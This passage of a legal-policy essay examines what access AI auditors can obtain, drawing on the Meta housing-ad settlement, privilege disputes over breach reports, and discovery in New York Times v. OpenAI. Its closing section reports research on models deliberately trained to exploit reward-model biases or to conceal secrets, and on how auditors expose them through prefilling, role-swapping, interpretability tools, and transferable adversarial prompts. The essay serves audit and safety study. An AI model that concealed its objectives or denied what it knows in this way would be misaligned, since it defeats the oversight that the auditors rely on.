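The judgment is due to run until February 2032, but both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google monopolized search and to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For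 Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, the committee will lose its legal basis. The committee has been hiring staff and dealing with complaints and recommendations. Its reports are confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge whether access to Google's code has made much difference.

### Meta's outside reviewer

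In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's system for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled the same day, and a federal court in Manhattan entered the settlement as a judgment.

An advertiser on Facebook can choose an eligible audience, such as adults living near Chicago, but Meta's software decides which of those people see the ad. Meta agreed to build a system to make the mix of people who see a housing ad, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, closer to that of the eligible audience. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the two groups and adjusts who sees the ad next.

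The settlement measures the gap between the groups, which it calls variance. If women make up 50% of the people eligible to see an ad for a flat but 58% of those who see it, the variance for sex is 8 percentage points. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets that it and Meta had agreed. By the end of that year, the variance had to be no more than 10% for the following shares of the housing ads covered:

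| Characteristic | Share of ads that had to meet the limit |
|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 81.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse became the independent reviewer. Meta had to report regularly on its results, and Guidehouse had to verify whether Meta was meeting the targets. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information necessary for that, and the court would settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose. Meta had consented to these powers, but because the settlement was also a court judgment, Meta couldn't refuse a request and wait, as SQM could.

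Guidehouse didn't get the Microsoft committee's general right to explore source code, systems and premises. If the figures were right, it didn't need to establish why the software had favoured one group. It also couldn't check the race figures against users' actual race, because Meta doesn't ask for it. Meta estimated race from people's names and where they lived, and added statistical noise to the totals to protect privacy. An error in the estimates could therefore make an ad's audience look more or less balanced than it was.

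The targets also allowed nearly a fifth of the ads to miss the limit for race. And because the measure starts from the eligible audience, it wouldn't detect discrimination in how an advertiser chose that audience. Meta had to deal with that separately, by restricting the targeting options for housing ads and dropping a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

Even so, the reviewer had a clear question, and the two sides did not have to argue about which algorithms were relevant. An AI developer could agree to similar targets for common behaviour, such as how often its model wrongly refuses harmless medical questions from different groups of users. The auditor would need reliable access to deployment logs and to the program that calculates the results, but might not need the weights. Such targets would work much less well for rare and very serious failures. A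 model that helps one user in ten million to make a weapon could meet almost any percentage target, so the auditor would have to look for that ability directly.

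## Data-breach reports and the privilege status of technical findings

Microsoft couldn't have kept its source code from the Technical Committee by claiming privilege, because programmers don't write code to get legal advice. For the same reason, privilege wouldn't cover most of what an AI auditor would want to see. A developer has a much stronger claim over what its lawyers write about a model, and possibly over tests they commission. Courts have considered a similar claim in lawsuits over stolen customer data, where companies tried to withhold technical reports on how the thieves got in.

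### Facts and communications

Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the facts that a client and a lawyer discuss. Suppose engineers send a model 1,000 requests for bomb-making instructions, and it gives usable instructions 12 times. The head of testing emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the company has to report this. In a later lawsuit, the other side can't get the email, but it can ask the head of testing under oath how often the model failed. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that the other side can question even employees who learned the facts only from a privileged report.

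A model's weights aren't a message to anyone, including a lawyer. Deployment logs do record conversations, but between users and a model. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A developer would also struggle to withhold logs on the ground that some users had discussed their own legal problems. O’Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) describes a decision that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude weren't privileged, partly because they weren't confidential.

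Work-product protection covers objects as well as documents. If lawyers had engineers fine-tune a copy of a model to prepare for a particular lawsuit, they could therefore try to withhold that copy, though not the model the public uses.

The line between facts and advice decided a dispute over OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, two datasets made from pirated books. Authors suing for copyright infringement wanted to know why. OpenAI said it had stopped using the data, but claimed privilege over its discussions with lawyers about the deletion. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found a waiver in November 2025, partly because OpenAI had given "non-use" as a reason after treating all its reasons as privileged. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce records of the discussions and let the authors question its in-house lawyers.

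Stein (2026) reversed that order in February in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He held that giving a reason that contained no legal advice couldn't waive privilege over the advice. On this reasoning, a developer can tell an auditor what data it deleted, when, and for what business reason, and still withhold what its lawyers thought about the deletion.

Wang had also found a waiver because OpenAI had put its good faith at issue. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) quotes her as saying that OpenAI could avoid the waiver only by explicitly giving up a good-faith defence. Stein disagreed, because OpenAI had only denied wilful infringement and had said it wouldn't offer evidence of its state of mind at trial. A developer that defended its release of a dangerous model by pointing to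 its lawyers' approval would have a weaker claim to privilege.

### The Capital One report

In July 2019 the bank Capital One confirmed that it had suffered a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later the bank and the law firm signed an agreement for Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate the breach under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant delivered its report in September. Customers who were suing the bank asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection.

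In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. His opinion in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* applies a two-part test for whether such a report is protected from disclosure. Litigation must have been a real likelihood when the investigator wrote the report, and the report must not have existed in essentially the same form without the litigation.

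Nobody disputed the first part of the test. Capital One failed the second because it had kept Mandiant on call since 2015. A statement of work from January 2019 already required Mandiant to respond to any breach, analyse it and write a report. The agreement with Capital One's lawyers, Debevoise, covered the same services on the same payment terms. The main difference was that Debevoise would direct the work and receive the results first. Capital One argued that an ordinary report would have concentrated on repairs, but it had the burden of proof and Trenga thought it had offered too little evidence.

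Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its outside accountant. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure ordered of data breach incident response report prepared for outside counsel*, the magistrate judge who first ruled on the report said that sharing it did not necessarily waive protection. But he took the sharing as evidence that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons.

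An AI developer that already has an outside tester under contract could easily end up in the same position. If a model did something dangerous and the developer's lawyers took over the tester's contract, they would have to show that the tester was now doing different work.

Capital One complained that the ruling would push companies to drop their regular investigators or bring in unfamiliar ones during an emergency. Trenga answered that companies could use different vendors, different scopes of work or different teams. His answer is fair as a matter of law, but it doesn't shorten the delay when a company under attack has to bring in new investigators.

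Courts have let other companies withhold similar reports. In 2017 a federal court in California protected Mandiant's report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian from disclosure. Mandiant had worked for Experian before, but the court treated that work as separate. Experian also hadn't given the full report to its internal team, and the court inferred from this that the report was more useful for the lawsuit than for fixing the security problems. Experian therefore strengthened its claim by keeping the full findings from the people best placed to act on them. Safety engineers at an AI company would presumably need the details of a failure just as much.

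### Reports that nobody writes

Lawyers have responded to this uncertainty by having investigators write less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer estimated that the share of investigations ending in a written report had fallen from about 75% before the Capital One ruling to at most 25%. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

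When lawyers did allow a report, they often shaped its wording. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommended nine repairs, the company made three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next breach, the list would be strong evidence of negligence.

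Many of the lawyers thought oral recommendations were good enough. Investigators were less happy with them, and one pointed out that he couldn't read out 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. Without a written report, the company also had nothing to check its progress against a year later, and its technical staff had a harder time persuading managers to pay for repairs.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common any of this is. They found many of the lawyers they interviewed through insurers' lists of approved firms, and lawyers on those lists were particularly likely to discourage reports. The percentages above are individual interviewees' estimates. But the lawyers described a practice that reflects badly on them, and the investigators, who had reason to resent it, described much the same thing.

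Several lawyers were more willing to allow a written report when the company's defences had been good than when they had been very poor. An AI auditor who asked for every incident report might therefore get full accounts of minor failures and nothing on the worst ones. To avoid this, the audit contract could require the developer to keep the raw test results and write a dated technical account of each serious incident, with any legal analysis in a separate document.

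A developer would object that people suing it could get those accounts too. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal addresses this by protecting material from a breach investigation, whether or not lawyers ran the investigation, while requiring the company to disclose specified evidence and analysis. Congress has provided some protection of this kind. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure must report certain cyber incidents to the federal government, but reporting doesn't waive privilege or work-product protection.

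### Safety tests that lawyers commission

While President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, Eichen and colleagues, who advise companies on AI law, wrote that no court had decided whether privilege covers the results of an AI safety test. No court appears to have decided the question since.

They think privilege would probably apply to *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, if lawyers directed it so that they could advise on specific laws. A lawyer might need to know, for example, whether a model reproduces copyrighted text or whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men. General performance testing would have a weaker claim to privilege. The law firm DLA Piper already offers lawyer-directed tests and has promoted them since 2024, according to its *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025).

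The closest precedents are tests that companies ran before any breach, and courts have mostly refused to protect them from disclosure. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, before a breach in 2015. The judge called the audits normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them. Work-product protection also almost never applies to such tests, because a company can't reasonably expect a lawsuit over a failure that hasn't happened. In 2019, a court did protect a consultant's work for the restaurant chain Arby's, because the consultant had worked only to help a lawyer judge whether Arby's met the payment-card industry's security standard.

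Most of an AI developer's pre-release testing looks more like Premera's audits. A developer that wants to know whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent needs the answer to decide whether to release the model, regardless of what its lawyers think. The developer would have a better claim to privilege for an investigation after a user has been hurt, because a lawsuit would then be likely.

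New AI safety laws could help either side of this argument. The laws give lawyers more reason to commission tests, because lawyers need the results to advise on compliance. But Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work doesn't become privileged just because a law requires it. A developer would have to run a legally required test even if nobody wanted legal advice.

Eichen and colleagues suggest running two programmes, one for business and one for legal advice. They take the idea from the retailer Target, which in 2015 kept a lawyer-led breach investigation private after running another for business purposes. Few companies may want to pay for this. Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said double investigations weren't common, and Target had a second one because the payment-card companies required it. In AI, the arrangement could also mean that the people who train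 a model never see the legal team's most worrying results.

Kip Boyle, a security consultant quoted by TechTarget, warns that copying lawyers on emails isn't enough to create privilege. He thinks privilege matters most when a company learns of a problem and decides not to fix it. An AI auditor would particularly want to see those decisions.

Even when a work-product claim succeeds, an opponent can get factual material by showing a substantial need for it and that getting the equivalent elsewhere would cause undue hardship. Lawyers' own opinions are nearly always protected. People suing over a breach seldom have such a need because they can usually get the underlying event logs. The need might arise more often in suits against AI developers, because nobody could rerun a test on a model that the developer had retired and deleted.

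Courts sometimes protect lawyers' documents about product research. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge in California refused to set aside privilege for certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users. The plaintiffs had invoked the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud.

### Showing the investigation to an auditor

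A developer whose investigation report is protected may lose that protection by letting an AI auditor read it. Two appeals court decisions about financial auditors offer the best guidance, and they treat privilege and work product differently.

Dow, the chemicals company, expected a dispute with the tax authorities over two of its partnerships. Its accountants, Deloitte, told Dow they needed two documents before they could give the company's accounts an unqualified opinion, so Dow gave them a memo by an in-house lawyer and an accountant, and a tax opinion from its outside lawyers. The government later demanded both documents from Deloitte. Sentelle (2010), in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP*, writing for the District of Columbia Circuit, let Dow keep them private.

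Dow couldn't have relied on attorney-client privilege once Deloitte had seen the documents. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because it exists to stop an opponent in a lawsuit from using the other side's preparation. Deloitte wasn't an adversary in any dispute over Dow's taxes, and it was unlikely to pass the documents to one because it had a professional duty not to disclose a client's confidential information without consent.

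Sentelle warned that a promise of secrecy has to be fairly strong. The same court had earlier found that promises to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" and to give notice before releasing it were too weak. Accountants must obey valid subpoenas, but they can refuse, as Deloitte did, to hand over protected material until the client has had a chance to object.

AI auditors have no established professional code like the accountants', so their contracts would have to require confidentiality. Even a strict clause needn't stop an auditor from publishing conclusions. Sentelle noted that accountants can give an opinion on a company's finances without revealing everything they have read. But if an auditor had to pass documents to a regulator that might sue the developer, the auditor could well become a conduit to an adversary.

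The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost privilege over the legal bills it showed to Defense Department auditors. Boudin (1997), in *United States of America v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, held for the First Circuit that the university had also lost any work-product protection for minutes of its governing bodies. The auditors were potential adversaries because they were checking MIT's expenses for a department that might dispute them. The protection was lost even though the tax authorities, not the Defense Department, now wanted the papers.

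MIT argued that it had been under pressure to disclose because it was a government contractor. Boudin replied that MIT had chosen to become a contractor. Sentelle was more sympathetic to Dow, and worried that companies would be less open with their auditors if candour meant losing their protection.

A developer that hires a private AI auditor is in a position closer to Dow's. It should expect to lose attorney-client privilege over anything its lawyers wrote and the auditor reads, but it has a good argument for keeping work-product protection if the auditor promises secrecy. A developer that shows the same investigation to a government evaluator is closer to MIT, at least if the evaluator's agency could take action against the developer. Without a pending case, neither developer could get a Rule 502(d) order to remove the risk.

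Neither decision binds the federal courts in California, where several leading AI developers are based. In the federal trial court that covers San Francisco, one judge found in 1986 that showing work product to an independent auditor waived protection, and another found in 2006 that it didn't.

The Deloitte decision also helps only if the investigation was work product to begin with. Capital One circulated its report widely, including to its accountant, and that counted against the company on this point. A developer that sends its lawyers' investigation to an AI auditor may not waive work-product protection, but it gives an opponent a reason to argue that the developer would have wanted the investigation even without the prospect of litigation.

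The auditor's own papers get less protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to create a work-product privilege for accountants. Sentelle accepted that a Deloitte memo recording a meeting with Dow's lawyers might contain Dow's work product, but sent the memo back to the trial judge to separate the lawyers' thinking from the rest. This reasoning might protect an AI auditor's notes on a developer's legal strategy, but probably not the auditor's measurements of what the model can do.

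The simplest course is to give the auditor the test results, logs and settings directly, and to leave out the lawyers' analysis unless the auditor needs it. The developer should also keep a list of every document it shows the auditor. MIT had to argue about three sets of minutes because it couldn't prove that the Defense Department's auditors had never received them.

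## Inspection of training data and chat logs in New York Times v. OpenAI

Training data and chat logs are rarely privileged, so a developer needs other grounds to withhold them from outsiders. OpenAI has mostly relied on the cost of producing them and on its users' privacy. It raised both objections in the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against it and Microsoft in December 2023. The suit is now part of the same consolidated litigation in which Judge Stein protected the advice OpenAI's lawyers gave about deleted datasets. The Times and the publishers that joined it, including the Daily News and Ziff Davis, wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used for training and how often ChatGPT repeated them to users. Magistrate Judge Wang handled most of the disputes over evidence, and Stein reviewed her orders when someone objected.

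### A room in San Francisco

The training data ran to several hundred terabytes of text, so OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect it instead of copying it for them. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (October 2024) sets out the terms. The publishers' lawyers and experts searched the data on a secured computer in a room in San Francisco, where they couldn't bring phones, cameras or drives. They could take notes on a second computer, but couldn't copy any training data into them. At the end of each day, they could copy the notes onto a storage device under OpenAI's supervision. They normally had to ask a week ahead to have their own software on the secured computer.

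In a joint letter to Wang that November, the News Plaintiffs, as the publishers call themselves, complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They said they had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their works, but did not know how many more there were. They wanted Wang to make OpenAI identify the works itself. OpenAI replied that it had built them a powerful machine and installed hundreds of tools, and that their experts had caused the disruptions by overloading the file system with badly written searches. It also said they had asked for software that didn't exist.

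On 14 November, the publishers lost about a week's work. Their letter, quoted in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, said OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one of the two virtual machines the publishers were using. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, and without it the publishers couldn't use the results. The publishers had no reason to think the engineers had erased them deliberately. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested, and said the publishers had kept their results on a drive meant for temporary files.

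Whoever was at fault, the publishers were storing their findings on a machine run by OpenAI, their opponent in the case. An AI auditor could accept a ban on copying training data, but it should insist that someone other than the developer keep daily backups of the auditor's own programs and results.

Courts can also order a company to produce training data instead of making it available in a secured room. In January 2025, a judge in a related California case ordered OpenAI to produce an entire training dataset under a new security protocol (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025).

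The publishers got much less access to the models. Wang gave them a week of free queries to OpenAI's commercial models, which is black-box access. Those queries didn't cover Deucalion, a custom Microsoft model, so the News Plaintiffs (2025) had to ask for access to it separately.

### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI keeps its output logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for storage. In January 2025 the publishers complained to Wang that OpenAI was still deleting ChatGPT conversations a year into the lawsuit. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

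Wang had wondered whether people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might then delete the conversation, which would make copying look rarer in the surviving logs than it was. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order to preserve user data overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence that it was needed. Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be infringing copyright.

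The inference was plausible and could be checked. A draft order from June, the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), provided for comparing samples of five million retained and five million deleted chats. MLex (2025) reported that in August Wang signed an order for OpenAI to sample chats that users had marked for deletion, after which the two sides would discuss what the results meant for the preservation order. The results are blacked out in the public version of a later filing. An AI auditor who suspects that deleted logs differ from the rest could ask for a similar comparison before asking a developer to keep everything.

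By October the preservation requirements excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). The European data-protection regulation that complicated Volkswagen's monitorship also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. An auditor of a global service may therefore find that deleted chats have been kept for users in some countries but not others.

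That month the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs, with some exceptions. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set the end date as 26 September, so the blanket duty lasted about four and a half months.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the chat logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. They later asked for 120 million dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, arguing that each additional record increased the cost.

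In defending its approach to sampling, OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, which a California judge had used in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic. The formula gives the number of conversations $n$ needed to estimate how often something happens:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here $p$ is the expected rate, $e$ is the acceptable error, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a behaviour is expected in half of all conversations, a sample of about 9,600 is enough to measure its rate to within one percentage point. If it is expected once in a million conversations, measuring its rate to within half that rate takes about 15 million. A sample of 20 million is far more than an AI auditor would need to study ordinary refusals, but not excessive for studying rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the sample would contain about two cases and could easily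 contain none.

The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to hand over all of it. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample by *n-gram matching*, which looks for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles, and to provide only the potentially relevant conversations.

On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing identifying details. She thought that even conversations without any of the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the rule that allows some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on what the copying is for and whether it harms the market for the original. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reported that in September she had refused to give OpenAI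 and Microsoft the logs of the Times's own AI tool, because the Times's use of AI wasn't the use at issue.

Her ruling on the sample also makes statistical sense. Matches alone don't show how rare they are unless the reader knows what the search missed, and a search for shared strings of words will miss most paraphrases. An AI auditor would have the same problem with logs a developer had selected by keyword.

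#### The privacy objection

Wang accepted that OpenAI's concern for its users was sincere. But according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought three safeguards were enough: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting what the publishers could do with the material through a protective order. OpenAI asked Stein to intervene and argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case. The publishers called the privacy objection a pretext.

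Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding no clear errors or mistakes of law, which was the standard for his review. OpenAI had cited a 2010 case about wiretapped conversations, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people who were wiretapped, because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

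The wiretap comparison is limited because someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness has chosen to tell OpenAI, but not a newspaper's lawyers. The case for the order therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI could remove identifying details from the chats and still leave them useful.

### Nineteen billion redactions

In December 2025 OpenAI produced its first version of the sample, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool to which it had added extra layers of masking. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per conversation. In January she called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs (2026) in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence.

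OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches. An AI auditor should test the redaction tool on a few thousand logs before the developer runs it on millions, and should agree beforehand which terms must stay visible.

The sample had also changed since the two sides agreed on it. The publishers say OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the chosen conversations and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what its lawyers called a processing error. Replacements can skew a sample if the missing conversations differ from the rest, and Wang had ordered the logs preserved because she thought deleted conversations might differ. The publishers also argue that the final sample contains too few conversations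 in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, such as their articles, to answer a question. An AI auditor could avoid some of these problems by having the developer set aside a copy of the sample on the day it is drawn.

### Searches that OpenAI had already run

The motion's most serious allegation is that the publishers spent two years looking for things that OpenAI already knew how to find. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyer told Wang that the company didn't have tools to search the training data efficiently. The publishers now say that OpenAI had already searched the training data for their articles and tested how often models repeated them, as part of an internal programme called Project Giraffe. They also say that by June 2023 OpenAI had a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

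The publishers rely largely on testimony from April 2026 by Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness. Wang had ordered him to testify a second time after finding that OpenAI's objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first session. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public filing, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the allegation. OpenAI had told Wang that Giraffe was an attempt to answer a different, though closely related, question. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The judges don't appear to have ruled on the motion.

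The 78 million conversations were among the 88 million logs that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026. Those logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. When the publishers asked about the 78 million conversations in May, OpenAI answered that they had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had apparently had access to them for a year without knowing what they were. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no document explaining every field in its conversation logs.

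A right to inspect "all training data" or "all logs" is much less useful without a guide to them. An AI auditor should start by asking the developer for a list of its datasets and of the searches and tests it has already run on them, and should have a named employee confirm that the list is complete.

### The case at the end of 2026

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI now relies on the sample of 20 million conversations that it tried not to hand over. It counted 24 verbatim reproductions in that sample, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

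Twenty-four in 20 million is a very low rate, but ChatGPT has produced tens of billions of conversations. If the sample is representative, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions, or between 8,000 and 18,000 after allowing for sampling error. The publishers say the sample isn't representative and want Stein to bar OpenAI from using it. Stein had not yet ruled on the September motions in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

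### Inspecting without a lawsuit

An AI auditor could copy most of these arrangements, including the random sample, the redaction and the secured room (or a secure enclave for tests on models). It would be much harder to reproduce the role of Magistrate Judge Wang, who ruled on the parties' disputes. The publishers counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences to get this evidence. An auditor working under a contract, with a few weeks before a model's release, has no time for that and usually has nobody to rule on motions. The contract therefore has to fix the sample size, the redaction method and the period for keeping logs before the work begins.

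The publishers could also give OpenAI the text of their articles to search for, and explain why a particular log mattered to their claims. An auditor looking for unexpected misuse has no such text, so it has a stronger need for a random sample. But it also has more difficulty showing that it needs any particular set of private conversations, and a developer could fairly ask it to start with a small sample and explain why it needs more.

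A confidentiality clause is also weaker than Wang's protective order, because a court can punish someone who breaks its order, while a developer usually has to sue an auditor who breaks a contract. Without a court order requiring disclosure, the developer needs another lawful basis for showing users' conversations to the auditor. The developer should tell users, before they type anything, that an outside auditor may read a sample of their chats with names removed.

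A developer has less reason to fight an auditor over every search than to fight the publishers, because an auditor isn't seeking damages. OpenAI offered to run some of the publishers' searches itself, and the two sides later spent three months negotiating which ones. An auditor could accept such an offer more readily than the publishers could, provided it could test the developer's search program by planting a few known passages in the data and seeing whether the program found them.

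## Experiments on what auditors find with and without access to model internals

The publishers suing OpenAI got much deeper access to its training data than to its models. An AI auditor negotiating for access needs to know which kinds of access are most useful. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by planting flaws in models and testing which auditors and tools find them.

### The argument for looking inside

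When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient, outside auditors of leading models usually had little more than that. Some in the industry wanted to keep access limited. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs.

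Casper and his co-authors objected that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, so a clean result proves much less than a failure does. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

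Many successful black-box attacks have depended on white-box access to another model. For example, researchers used an open model's gradients to build adversarial prompts that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

Internals might also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. An auditor checking whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear could compare thousands of answers and still miss the wording that triggers the behaviour. But if a classifier can't predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them.

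Casper and colleagues supported fine-tuning access by citing experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Their reasons for access to documents and data were more practical. A developer's own code, for instance, can save an auditor weeks of setting up a fine-tuning run. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets had also found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

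Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques, and many of their examples came from image classifiers and chatbots that are now obsolete. They didn't give auditors different kinds of access to the same model and compare the auditors' findings.

### The model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in 2025. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, this hidden motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To win, a team had to do more than notice a habit like the chocolate; it had to work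 out that all the habits served to please the reward model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The techniques included *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic. In another, black-box technique, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering may reveal it when writing as the user.

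So people can find an objective that a model has been trained to hide. But four teams are too few to establish how much each kind of access contributed, especially because auditors differ in skill and can't repeat the game once they know the answer. The game also didn't test auditors on models with no hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, because agents can repeat it from scratch as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled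 water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to winning. Part of the success therefore came from a kind of outside-the-box access that evaluators seldom get. The search may also have been unusually easy, because researchers often plant a flaw by training a model on invented documents that describe it, and a search can find those documents. A real developer's training data is unlikely to describe the flaw.

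A later experiment comes closer to separating the contribution of internals from that of training data. A *natural language autoencoder* translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data, so access to internals can sometimes make up for missing data. However, Anthropic built the models, tools and agents, and it used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test its 2025 agents, so success rates may be lower elsewhere.

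### Tests in which black-box tools did better

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that simpler methods can work better than reading activations. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret.

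The best method was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. With prefilling or the trick of writing the user's message, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped on these two secrets, but less. A model asked directly could refuse without using its secret, and its activations then often held no trace of it. No method worked well on the secret word.

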